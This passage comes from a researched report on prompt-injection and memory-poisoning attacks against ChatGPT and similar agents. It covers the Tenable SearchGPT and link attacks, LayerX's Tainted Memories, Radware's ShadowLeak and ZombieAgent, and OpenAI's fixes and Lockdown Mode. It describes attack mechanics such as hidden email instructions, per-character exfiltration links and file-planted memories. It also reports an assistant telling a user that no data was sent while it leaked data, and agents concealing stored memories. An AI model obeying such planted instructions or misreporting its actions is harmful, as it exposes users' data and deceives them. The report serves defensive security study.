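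Rehberger proposed two further limits, though he had not tested whether OpenAI already had them. ChatGPT could store each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit would not produce a second request, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. If requests also arrived in no reliable order, an attacker with 37 links would learn only which ones ChatGPT had opened, which is at most 37 bits, or about seven characters. The attacker could avoid this limit by preparing a separate set of links for each character position, as Radware had already done to keep its characters in order.

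Addresses that the user enters in a message may provide a second opening. As Rehberger understands the rule, these count as safe for the rest of the chat even if they are not in the index, which helps users who want a summary of an unlisted page. In Schwartzman's 2024 attack, the victim entered the attacker's links by pasting in code that contained them. The exception would cover those links unless OpenAI treats pasted text differently from typed text.

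Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude assistant. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetched. A malicious page can no longer supply the links for Claude to choose from, but the tool also can't move from one page to the next as a person would.

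### Leaks and links outside the rule

A check on links also does nothing about data that leaves by another route. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one such route in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access from that environment, but it could still look up domain names. A lookup passes the requested name to other servers, so an attacker could receive data hidden in the name. The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a custom GPT built for the attack. In one demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that an uploaded medical file had not been sent anywhere while the attacker's server was receiving details from it. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

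Rehberger also warned that a developer at OpenAI might build a new feature without knowing about the link check, much as the company had released apps without url_safe. A report from May 2026 raises this possibility but doesn't settle it. Permiso, a security company, found that ChatGPT's website automatically loaded images from a page it had just summarised and made the page's links clickable (The Hacker News, 2026). The public-index rule allows automatic loading of images that OpenAI's crawler has already seen. If the site also loaded images the crawler had not seen, the check was missing or failed. Permiso's main concern was phishing, which the rule was not meant to prevent, since a public address can still lead to a fake login page.

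### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. It launched the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the mode's restrictions deterministic, meaning they do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

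As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gives these restrictions:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds.
- It may not display images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate them.
- Deep research and agent mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks by itself, are off.
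- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace.
- On personal and self-serve Business accounts, ChatGPT cannot use live connections to outside services, or make changes in connected apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections.

Cached browsing prevents ChatGPT from leaking information through its choice of links. ChatGPT can still pick one of 37 pages according to the user's age, but it reads a stored copy, so no request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker learns nothing from the choice. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

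OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and an app that can post or edit something an outsider sees can also leak data. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable such actions unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

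Lockdown Mode also "does not change memory", according to the help page. With the mode on, ChatGPT can still save and use memories, and users can still upload files. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could cause a wrong answer. It does not discuss whether such an instruction could plant a memory, but none of the listed restrictions would prevent that. Turning the mode on does not remove earlier memories. If one contains an instruction to leak data, that memory is still available when the user turns the mode off for a chat that needs the live web.

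### What this means for a poisoned memory

The link checks are valuable against memories planted to steal data. A SpAIware instruction that adds the user's messages to an image address should fail under the public-index rule, even if the user never finds the memory, though it may work again if a new gap opens. A ZombAI-style memory is more adaptable because it can fetch new instructions from a public page after OpenAI closes the old route.

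The checks do not protect against memories planted to mislead. OpenAI's deep research system card treats inaccurate answers and data exfiltration as separate harms of prompt injection. OpenAI restricted web addresses to prevent exfiltration, but relied on training the model to resist attacks that cause inaccurate answers. In OpenAI's tests, the training reduced the success rate of attacks that tried to insert a random location into an answer from 3.5% to 0.5% for text attacks, and from 18.5% to 2.6% for attacks involving images. Those tests measured whether the model obeyed a hostile source, not whether it would doubt a false statement already among the user's memories.

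If the woman who asked about tomatoes had turned on Lockdown Mode after ChatGPT saved her age as 71, she could still have gotten an exercise plan for someone more than twice her age, because writing the plan involves no URL to check.

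## Memory writes triggered by web pages and links

The link checks and Lockdown Mode limit the data that leaves ChatGPT but do not control what it saves to memory. Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers reported that three ordinary actions could trigger a memory write: asking ChatGPT to summarise a web page, clicking a link that opened ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in, and opening a malicious page while logged in.

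### A second model that reads the web

Rehberger had planted memories through web pages in May 2024. When Tenable studied browsing later that year, it found that ChatGPT used a separate language model, which called itself SearchGPT, to open pages. The researchers had stored a memory asking for emojis in replies, but SearchGPT's replies contained none. Tenable concluded that SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, and had far fewer capabilities than ChatGPT.

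According to Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-11, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI likely kept private data out of SearchGPT to make prompt injection less dangerous. The researchers found that a hostile page could still easily take over SearchGPT, but could not leak private data from it.

SearchGPT's answers entered ChatGPT's context whether ChatGPT passed them on unchanged or reworked them, and ChatGPT could read and write memories. An attacker could exploit this by getting SearchGPT to print instructions for ChatGPT. For example, a comment below the article about tomatoes could tell SearchGPT, which cannot write memories itself, to end its summary with a line telling ChatGPT to record that the woman is 71.

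OpenAI had separated the two models' access, but text still passed from SearchGPT to ChatGPT. SearchGPT summarizes the words on a page, so whoever wrote those words has some control over the summary. The handover also hid where the text came from. In a related technique that Tenable named Conversation Injection, SearchGPT's reply ended with an instruction. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instruction among its own replies and followed it. "Essentially, ChatGPT is prompt-injecting itself," the researchers wrote. A display bug let them hide the instruction from the user while ChatGPT could still read it.

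A stricter separation would have kept SearchGPT's free text away from ChatGPT. The software could have shown the summary to the user and left it out of ChatGPT's context, though the user could not then have asked ChatGPT follow-up questions about the article. Alternatively, SearchGPT could have returned only fixed fields, such as a date or a price. A hostile page could still supply a false price, but a field that accepts only numbers cannot contain a written instruction. Neither approach suits a general request to summarise and discuss an article, which may be why OpenAI let ChatGPT read the text.

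OpenAI could instead have marked the summary as untrusted. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a similar idea on documents in their simulated assistant, wrapping outside text in markers and adding a strict reminder not to form memories from it. For planted preferences and beliefs, this cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from almost 100% to 4.6%. On the slightly older GPT-5.4, the rate fell only to 69.6%, and it rose to 84.0% once they adapted the attack to the defence. Because the effect varies so much between models, a new model would need its own test.

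### Comments and search results

An attacker could use a popular website without owning it, by posting instructions in its comments. Tenable tested this by putting instructions in the comment sections of blogs it had set up and asking ChatGPT to summarise the posts. On a real news site, one comment could reach every reader who asked for a summary, if the site published the comment and SearchGPT read that far down the page.

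The researchers also got hostile text into ChatGPT without the user choosing a page. They built websites on obscure subjects, including a humorous one about their own team, the "LLM Ninjas". The sites showed the hostile text only when SearchGPT visited, so that the search engine would not reject a page full of instructions. After OpenAI's crawler had indexed the change, asking ChatGPT a simple question about the LLM Ninjas brought the text into the conversation.

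This removes the user's last chance to avoid a suspicious site, but the demonstration had an advantage most attackers would lack, because no other site was competing to answer questions about the LLM Ninjas. A hostile page about growing tomatoes would have to rank above thousands of harmless ones. The method seems better suited to narrow subjects, such as a small company or a little-known person, where an attacker's page could plausibly rank first.

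In the memory attack, the researchers had SearchGPT make ChatGPT save a false preference that every reply should include a hidden leak of the user's private data. Each later reply sent data out through the gap url_safe left for bing.com addresses. ChatGPT still showed the "Memory updated" notice when it saved the entry.

### What is known about a fix

Tenable first contacted OpenAI about the memory attack on 23 December 2024, and an automatic reply directed it to Bugcrowd. A week later Tenable said it could not use Bugcrowd, and OpenAI answered that it could help only through the bounty programme. Later the same day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report. On 3 January 2025 OpenAI added another person to the conversation. The timeline then lists six requests for a status update, ending on 16 March 2025, and no answer.

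As of December 2026, the advisory still includes the line "A solution has yet to be deployed." This is good evidence that no solution had been deployed by March 2025, when the timeline ends, but weak evidence about 2026, because companies do not always update old advisories.

The November 2025 report, *HackedGPT*, leaves the same gap. Tenable did most of the research on GPT-4o, then repeated several attacks on GPT-5. It labelled the phishing, comment and search demonstrations as working on GPT-5, but the memory demonstration only as GPT-4o. Tenable did not report whether the memory attack failed on GPT-5 or was not tested on it. GPT-4o was still available to users who preferred it.

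The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had addressed some of the seven problems, and TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reported fixes to some issues in GPT-5 while others remained. Neither account specifies whether OpenAI had fixed the memory attack.

In the GPT-5 comment demonstration, SearchGPT read a hostile comment and passed an instruction to ChatGPT, which followed it after the user's next message. SearchGPT's text could therefore still control ChatGPT on GPT-5, but the demonstration did not show whether ChatGPT would also have saved a memory because of that text. OpenAI could have blocked the memory write without fixing the handover between the two models, but Tenable did not report such a change.

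Pulipaka and colleagues ran the closest later test on the live ChatGPT website and reported it in May 2026. They planted memories through documents, so their success does not show that the SearchGPT route still worked. In simulations, they also tried an attack more like Tenable's comments, a fake user review appended to a document. For planted preferences and beliefs, it succeeded only 3.0% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 4.2% on GPT-5.5, far less often than the attack text they had refined by automated search. A crude comment below an article would therefore probably fail on these newer models, but a carefully prepared one might succeed.

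### Links that fill in and send a prompt

ChatGPT accepted prompts included in its web address, which is convenient for bookmarks and browser shortcuts. In April 2025, researchers at Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted these prompts as soon as the page opened. According to Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-22, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), one click on a link prepared by an attacker could make ChatGPT change how it answered and save the change to memory. The address could also select the model and turn on web search. An attacker could make the attack less obvious by writing a prompt that only asked for a summary of a web page and putting the harmful instructions on that page.

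This attack differs from ordinary indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message. Training ChatGPT to distrust web pages would not help, since users can legitimately ask it to remember things. Only the software around the model can detect that the text came from a link, so the defense has to be built there. Tenable rated this flaw as high severity and the SearchGPT flaw as medium.

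OpenAI responded much faster than it had to the report about SearchGPT. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April. By 22 April OpenAI had released a fix to 1% of users, and on 30 April it said all users had it. On 6 May Tenable found that the attack still worked. Two days later OpenAI asked the researchers for ideas, and they suggested further fixes. On 11 July, three days before the planned publication, OpenAI told them it had improved url_safe and added protection against automatic submission.

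The new protection relied on Sec-Fetch-Site, a label that browsers attach to requests to show whether another website triggered them. ChatGPT could therefore treat a click on a stranger's page differently from an address that the user typed. After a click like that, it would presumably still fill in the prompt but wait for the user to send it, although the advisory doesn't describe the new behaviour. The advisory also doesn't explain how OpenAI handles links in desktop email programs, which browsers may treat as addresses the user opened directly.

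### Companies that ask to be remembered

Seven months after that fix, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were using links of this kind to promote themselves. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, intended to influence what an assistant remembered. Many were behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". A typical prompt contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some also included whole passages of advertising copy.

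All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several of the prompts promoted sites giving health or financial advice. The technique took little skill, because free software was available for adding such buttons to a website. Its promoters marketed it as a "growth hack" for getting AI systems to cite a site more often.

These attempts fit the definition of memory poisoning even though they involve no hacking. A person who clicks the button wants a summary, not for ChatGPT to keep recommending the company that wrote the article. If the woman clicked the button on a gardening shop's page about tomatoes, ChatGPT might recommend that shop when she asked about fertiliser months later. She would have little reason to suspect the recommendation, because assistants often recommend shops.

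Advertising may also be easy to plant in memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals for their document attacks, while false personal attributes, such as a wrong age, tended to be harder.

Microsoft's report is strong evidence that companies tried to poison assistants' memories, but it does not show how often they succeeded on ChatGPT. Microsoft listed ChatGPT's addresses among the link formats and wrote that companies were targeting every major AI platform. It did not publish the number of prompts aimed at ChatGPT, the number of people who clicked, or how often any assistant saved the requested memory. One illustration shows a fictional site in an assistant's stored memories after a click, but the report does not name the assistant. Microsoft also wrote that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. The company sells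 both a competing assistant and email security software, and the report includes search queries for finding these links with the software.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT still sent such prompts automatically in 2026. Reflectiz, which sells website security, says in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that the prompts run immediately, without confirmation, for logged-in users of ChatGPT and three other assistants. That conflicts with what OpenAI told Tenable in July 2025. The fix may have had exceptions or stopped working, or Reflectiz may have described the assistants together without testing each one. Microsoft's account is ambiguous because it describes the links as executing automatically, but its illustration shows the prompt in the assistant's input field.

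Even a fix that works perfectly would give limited protection against these buttons. A user who has clicked "Summarize with AI" expects to see a request for a summary and will probably send it, especially if the sentence about remembering the company comes at the end. The confirmation would need to single out that sentence, for example with a separate question such as "Save this company as a trusted source?"

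### The same mistake in the agent builder

In June 2026 Zenity Labs found that ChatGPT's builder for Workspace Agents, which perform scheduled tasks in an organisation's connected apps, also submitted prompts from links. One click could create and launch an agent that checked the victim's email for new instructions every few minutes. The prompt could also turn off the approval the agent normally needed before sending email. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* notes that the victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one app already connected.

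The attack, which its discoverers named AgentForger, persisted through the agent's schedule rather than a memory, so clearing ChatGPT's memories would not have stopped it. It is relevant here because a newer page had the same automatic submission problem that OpenAI had dealt with on the main chat page almost a year earlier. The iOS and macOS apps similarly lacked url_safe after the web version received it.

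OpenAI fixed AgentForger on 8 June, four days after the report. The fix for the main chat page had taken 87 days. Zenity Labs and SecurityWeek give the date of the AgentForger fix but do not describe how it works.

### Tainted Memories

In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, announced an attack it called Tainted Memories. The victim only had to be logged in to ChatGPT and follow a link to a malicious page. The page then planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery, a web attack that long predates language models.

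When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a small file called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with later requests so the user does not have to log in each time. In a forgery attack, a page on one site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. If the browser attaches the cookie, the second site may treat the request as the user's own. Attackers have used this method to change account passwords and transfer money.

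Web developers have reliable defences against cross-site request forgery that don't depend on a language model judging whether text is hostile. A site can require each request to include a secret value that only its own pages receive. It can also tell the browser not to attach its cookies to requests from other sites, or check the Sec-Fetch-Site header and reject requests that come from elsewhere.

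LayerX withheld the technical details to keep others from repeating the attack, so it is unclear how the forged request changed ChatGPT's memory. The request may have written to the stored memories directly, in which case the model was not involved and no training could have prevented the write. Or it may have submitted a prompt that led ChatGPT to save a memory, which would make the attack similar to the link-based attacks Tenable had reported. LayerX demonstrated the attack in Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, so the protections OpenAI had announced in July had not stopped it.

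LayerX presented the flaw as the first vulnerability in Atlas, although it also said the attack worked on ChatGPT users in any browser. It gave two reasons for singling out Atlas: users are logged in to ChatGPT by default, and the browser blocked only 5.8% of 103 malicious pages in the company's test, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. The test measured how well each browser blocks harmful pages in general, not how often the memory attack succeeds. Blocking a malicious page protects the user from a forged request on it, but the flaw is in ChatGPT's website.

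LayerX also described the attack as a way to "execute remote code". In its published example, a planted memory caused ChatGPT to add a hidden download to a script the user had requested. The downloaded code would run on the user's computer only if the user ran the script. ChatGPT included a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss, and LayerX acknowledged that ChatGPT blocked some attempts. The danger is still serious for programmers who run generated code without reading it.

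LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing, but its post does not mention a reply or a fix. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) repeats LayerX's account without a comment from OpenAI. Four days before LayerX published, Fortune (2025) carried a general statement from OpenAI about the risks of Atlas. The statement mentioned systems for detecting attack campaigns and a mode in which ChatGPT acts without the user's logins. It came before the report and did not mention forged requests, so it was not a response to Tainted Memories. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, but these accounts do not establish that it did.

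A better-documented case from October 2026 shows why OpenAI must protect the user's session as well as the model. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, summarised an attack by the security company Parameter Labs. A signed-in user who opened a malicious shared chat could unknowingly run the attacker's code as part of ChatGPT's own website. The code could read the user's private data and act on the user's behalf. Willison's summary does not mention memory, but the attacker might well have been able to edit it too. Checks on requests from other sites would not have stopped the attack, because its requests came from ChatGPT's own page. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid a $5,000 bounty.

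### Where each fix acted

OpenAI's changes affected different points in these attacks, and the public evidence about them is uneven.

| Route to a memory write | What OpenAI is known to have done | Where the measure acts | Latest evidence on this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page read by SearchGPT | Kept SearchGPT away from memories before the report | At the reading step, by limiting what the hijacked reader can access | No fix recorded by March 2025; memory attack shown only on GPT-4o in November 2025 |
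| Link that submits a prompt | Restricted automatic submission and improved url_safe, as reported in July 2025 | Before the model reads the prompt, and when data leaves | Reflectiz described prompts as still running immediately in 2026, contrary to OpenAI's account |
| Forged request from another site | No response recorded | Unknown | LayerX described the attack in October 2025 without a fix |

None of the known changes added a check to the memory write itself. In May 2024, Rehberger proposed a confirmation step for chats with untrusted content. That step would have covered the SearchGPT attack if the software had also treated SearchGPT's summaries as untrusted.

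A rule that applied only when a conversation contained outside content would not have covered a prompt from a link unless the software recorded where the prompt came from, because the conversation would appear to contain only the user's own words. Asking the user before every memory write would be simpler and would cover both web pages and links, but it would also interrupt users who want ChatGPT to remember something, such as that they are vegetarian.

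A forged request that wrote to memory directly could get past either rule, since the question in the chat might never appear. To stop that, OpenAI's server would have to refuse any memory change without proof of the user's approval, in a form that another website could not supply.

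## Memory and connected apps: the ZombieAgent disclosure

According to Radware, OpenAI did not let a chat use both memory and connected apps, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In September 2025, Radware reported an attack, which it named ZombieAgent, that got around this restriction. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that December. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's help pages listed connected apps among the sources that memory draws on.

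### An inbox that strangers can write to

Someone who puts hostile text on a web page has to wait for a user, or ChatGPT's search tool, to pick that page. Email is easier because anyone who knows the user's address can send them a message, and ChatGPT may read it the next time the user asks about their mail. Similarly, SecurityWeek reports that in a 2025 attack by Zenity, an attacker needed only the victim's email address to share a malicious file with them on Google Drive. Radware also lists calendar invitations, Teams messages and GitHub issues as possible entry points.

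The inbox also holds much of what an attacker would want to steal, such as payslips, test results and bank letters. ChatGPT may read a malicious email and this private data in the same task, whereas an attacker using a malicious web page can only take what is already in the conversation or in memory.

Memory makes this worse because the attacker's influence can outlast the task. Zenity showed this in August 2025 with ChatGPT's Google Drive connection. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of Zenity's talk, describes two planted memories. One made ChatGPT recommend a malicious software library to a user who asked for code, and the other made it talk the user into a foolish decision. OpenAI paid a $1,111 bounty. The summary lists the problem as fixed but adds "injection we used no longer works", which leaves open whether a differently worded injection would still work.

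A planted memory can be a false fact rather than a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack in which someone emails an AI agent's user that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the address and later uses it when the user asks it to write to the colleague, so the message goes to the attacker. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish this email from an identical one sent by an honest colleague, which the user would want the agent to remember.

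Emails can also plant memories without the user noticing. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), the attacker could send only one email and got no feedback from the target. The email had to get a memory stored, keep the agent from revealing this in its reply, and change the agent's later behaviour. It did all three in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. Neither agent is ChatGPT, but the results show why OpenAI might want a barrier between a user's inbox and their saved memories.

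### ShadowLeak

Radware's earlier attack, ShadowLeak, published in September 2025, stole data from an inbox without using memory. It targeted the deep research agent when it had access to Gmail and the web. The attacker sent an email containing instructions that the victim couldn't see, for example in white text on a white background. When the victim asked for a report on the day's email, the agent read this message along with a genuine one from a personnel department. It then sent an employee's name and address to a server that Radware controlled.

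Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented the request as the user's own. Radware eventually found it fairly easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but harder to get the software to carry out a suspicious web request. The software's restrictions were inconsistent, so a request that failed once could succeed on another try. The agent also would not put readable personal data in a web address, but it would include the data in encoded form. Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

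Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the report to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) and said the company continually improves its safeguards, but did not describe the fix. Radware told The Record that it had not seen attackers exploit the flaw.

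Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* connects ShadowLeak to the ban on altering links. Radware then got around the ban by supplying a finished link for each character, which let it extract data again. But each theft still depended on the user asking ChatGPT to do something with their email. To steal from every conversation, an attacker had to make ChatGPT return to the hostile email by itself, which a planted memory could do.

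### Two rules and the order they missed

According to Radware, OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two rules:

- If ChatGPT used connected apps in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat.
- ChatGPT could not open an attacker's address that it had found in memory.

Radware does not say when OpenAI introduced these rules. If Zenity planted its memories through the Drive connection itself, the first rule either was not yet in force that summer or did not cover that route.

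Both rules address real attacks. The first should keep a hostile email from saving a memory, and the second should stop a memory like SpAIware's, which contained the attacker's address.

Under the first rule, ChatGPT lost access to memory once it had used an app, but it could still read memory first and use an app afterwards. This was probably the usual order, since saved memories were in the context from the start of a chat. If ChatGPT then opened the inbox, switching memory off would not have removed the planted instruction already in its context.

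The attacker still had to plant the memory. Radware did this with a file that the user uploaded to ChatGPT. The file did not come through a connected app, so the first rule did not apply, and ChatGPT could follow the file's instructions to create, change or delete memories. The rule might have blocked those instructions if ChatGPT had read the same file from Google Drive.

Radware's file planted two instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The first was to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The email contained the links for sending data out, so the rule against opening addresses from memory did not apply.

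| Order of events | Rule on memory and apps | Rule on addresses in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reads a hostile email, then tries to save a memory | Blocks the save | Does not apply | No planted memory |
| ChatGPT reads a shared file, then saves a memory | Does not apply, because the chat used no app | Does not apply | Planted memory |
| ChatGPT reads a planted memory, then tries to open an address in it | Does not apply | Blocks the address | No leak |
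| ChatGPT reads a planted memory, then opens the attacker's email and the links in it | Allows this order | Does not apply, because the links came from the email | Leak |

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples receives a tomato-growing guide as an attachment and uploads it to ChatGPT for a summary. The guide plants Radware's first memory. Weeks later, in a new chat, she asks for an exercise plan. ChatGPT reads the memory, opens the attacker's email, sends out whatever information the email specifies, and then writes her plan.

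Radware doesn't explain how the two planted memories could work together. The first memory made ChatGPT open an email at every message, which under the first rule should have stopped it from saving anything in that chat. But the second memory relied on ChatGPT saving sensitive information. ChatGPT may have saved it before opening the email, or the rule may have had other gaps. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* repeats the rule and the bypass but doesn't explain this either.

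OpenAI seems to have separated memory from connected apps more strictly in ChatGPT's developer mode. In *ChatGPT can't create new memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from after the release of GPT-5, a user complained that nothing happened when they asked ChatGPT to remember something. Another user traced the problem to developer mode, which was turned on in the connector settings. A third noted that ChatGPT now described memory as off in that mode, and objected that this made it harder to give detailed instructions for custom tools. If ChatGPT can neither read nor write memory, the order of events no longer matters. But it is a lot to ask ordinary users to give up personalisation to get help with their email.

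### What the planted memories did

In Radware's main demonstration, the user had to share a file only once. ChatGPT then leaked data before it answered each message, including in new chats.

The arrangement resembles ZombAI, except that the instructions were in the victim's inbox instead of on GitHub. An attacker could presumably change them by sending another email, although Radware doesn't report trying this. GitHub can remove a malicious page when someone reports it, but an email that looks like routine office mail could stay in an inbox for years.

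Radware also altered medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Radware does not say what it changed or what the advice was. This may be more worrying for safety than the leaks, because the attack needed only a shared file and a memory write. It used no connected app, outside server or link, and neither of the two rules would have stopped it.

Another demonstration showed how the attack could spread. A hostile email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same message to each address. Radware says in its threat advisory that a compromised agent may write and send the new messages itself, but the technical report does not demonstrate this.

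Radware, which sells security products, claims more in its marketing than its research shows. In its press release, Radware (2026) describes how the attack plants rules in memory, then immediately suggests that one malicious email could start a worm-like campaign. In the technical report, the memory came from a file that the user had to share with ChatGPT, so the persistent version was not a "zero-click" attack. The release also quotes a Radware vice president as saying that attackers "are already exploiting" the lack of visibility into AI agents. It gives no example, and its legal notice lists the claim as a forward-looking statement. Radware later cited ZombieAgent when it launched a product for protecting AI agents.

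Radware's core finding has outside support. Bugcrowd reproduced an attack from the report, and OpenAI treated it as a vulnerability to fix. Radware does not specify which attack Bugcrowd reproduced, so this supports the data leak more firmly than the planted memories.

### From the report to the fix

Radware submitted its report on 26 September 2025 and answered Bugcrowd's request for more details the next day. On 29 September it sent an improved version of the attack, for which it reported a success rate of 100%. Bugcrowd confirmed on 30 September that it had reproduced the attack and passed the report to OpenAI. Four weeks later, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

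Radware records the fix in a single line of its timeline, without describing what OpenAI changed. The only known change is the public-index rule for links in emails, which blocks the links Radware used. That is enough to explain why the demonstrated leak stopped working. Nothing on record shows that OpenAI also blocked the reverse order of events or stopped shared files from being used to create memories.

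Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to plant memories in a 2026 test on the live ChatGPT website, which suggests that files could still write memories. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's December fix never covered files, in which case the attack on medical history would have remained possible after the vulnerability was officially closed. Alternatively, OpenAI may have tightened its handling of files in December and loosened it later.

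There is also no sign that OpenAI removed memories that attackers planted before the fix. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) treats the specific loophole as closed but the underlying problem as unsolved. It advises users to be careful about which apps they connect and to regularly review what ChatGPT has remembered.

Blocking memory writes from shared files would have been a more complete remedy, because it would have stopped both the leak and the false medical history before anything was saved. But a user who uploads a CV or a training plan may well want ChatGPT to remember something from it, so the confirmation step Rehberger proposed would probably work better than a ban. Radware recommends in its advisory that an agent's permission to read be separated from its power to act. If OpenAI counted saving a memory as an action, that principle would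 lead to a similar control.

### What OpenAI says about the separation

OpenAI's help pages describe something like the first rule, but more vaguely. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that some app calls, sensitive sources, research workflows or connected content "can block new Memory writes". According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* in November 2026, ChatGPT could remember relevant information from an app unless the app or connected source restricted this. OpenAI's page on Google apps from the same month states that whether ChatGPT saves a new memory depends on the source, the workflow and product restrictions.

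These statements confirm that OpenAI can block memory writes based on where the information comes from, but OpenAI does not list which sources and workflows trigger a block. A user who connects Gmail cannot tell from these pages whether a stranger's email can lead to a new memory. On these pages, OpenAI presents the restrictions as a matter of privacy and data use and does not connect them with prompt injection or ZombieAgent. It also does not mention the second rule, on addresses found in memory, although the public-index rule should now cover many of them.

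### Whether the separation still holds

ChatGPT generally no longer keeps memory out of chats that use connected apps. As of October 2026, OpenAI lists "content from connected apps, such as Gmail" among memory's possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Apps can also use memories. When a user asks the design app Canva for a flyer, for example, the app may draw on a memory that the user runs a dog-walking business. Neither would be possible if memory were kept out of every chat with a connected app.

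UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026), a company blog post, gives 5 May 2026 as the launch date of a display that shows which saved memories, past chats, files and connected Gmail messages shaped an answer. If the date is right, ChatGPT was using emails to personalise answers less than five months after the ZombieAgent fix. OpenAI says this use of app content makes ChatGPT more helpful, but has not said whether it reconsidered the security rule first.

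The narrower restriction on new memory writes from certain sources remains. It could still stop ChatGPT from saving a memory because of a hostile email, if Gmail is one of those sources. It would not prevent the sequence Radware exploited, in which the memory already existed when ChatGPT opened the inbox. An email might also affect an answer without any saved memory, if ChatGPT consults it as a source of personal context. How automatic memory handles such content is a separate question, because it works in the background and not within a single chat.

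According to OpenAI, eligible users can now set up ChatGPT tasks that run on each new Gmail message, Slack message or change to a GitHub project. Radware's attacks took effect only after the user wrote to ChatGPT. With a Gmail task, a stranger's email can bring hostile text into ChatGPT's context without the user writing anything. Users can limit a Gmail task to particular senders or subjects, and a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. OpenAI does not say whether these tasks can save memories.

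App permission settings offer some protection against a ZombieAgent-style memory. A user can require ChatGPT to ask before it reads anything from an app. If the woman had chosen that setting, ChatGPT would have asked to open her email when she requested an exercise plan, which would have been an obvious warning. A user who allows all reading in advance would not be asked. Disconnecting Gmail would cut ChatGPT off from the attacker's instructions, but the planted memory would still be there if she reconnected it.

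## Memory in ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

A product that browses for its user can open dozens of pages in one task, and any of them could contain hostile text. OpenAI released two such products in 2025. It turned memory off in ChatGPT agent, which it released in July. In the Atlas browser, released in October, it kept ChatGPT's memory for ordinary chats and also offered browser memories, notes derived from the pages a user visited.

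### Why OpenAI turned memory off in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could research a subject across many websites, fill in forms, run code and read from connected apps. It combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a visual web browser. Because the new agent had more tools available at once, OpenAI expected prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products.

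OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch on 17 July, lists turning memory off as one of six measures against prompt injection. OpenAI did this "to mitigate the risk of prompt injections attempting to exfiltrate data from memory", and said it might revisit the decision.

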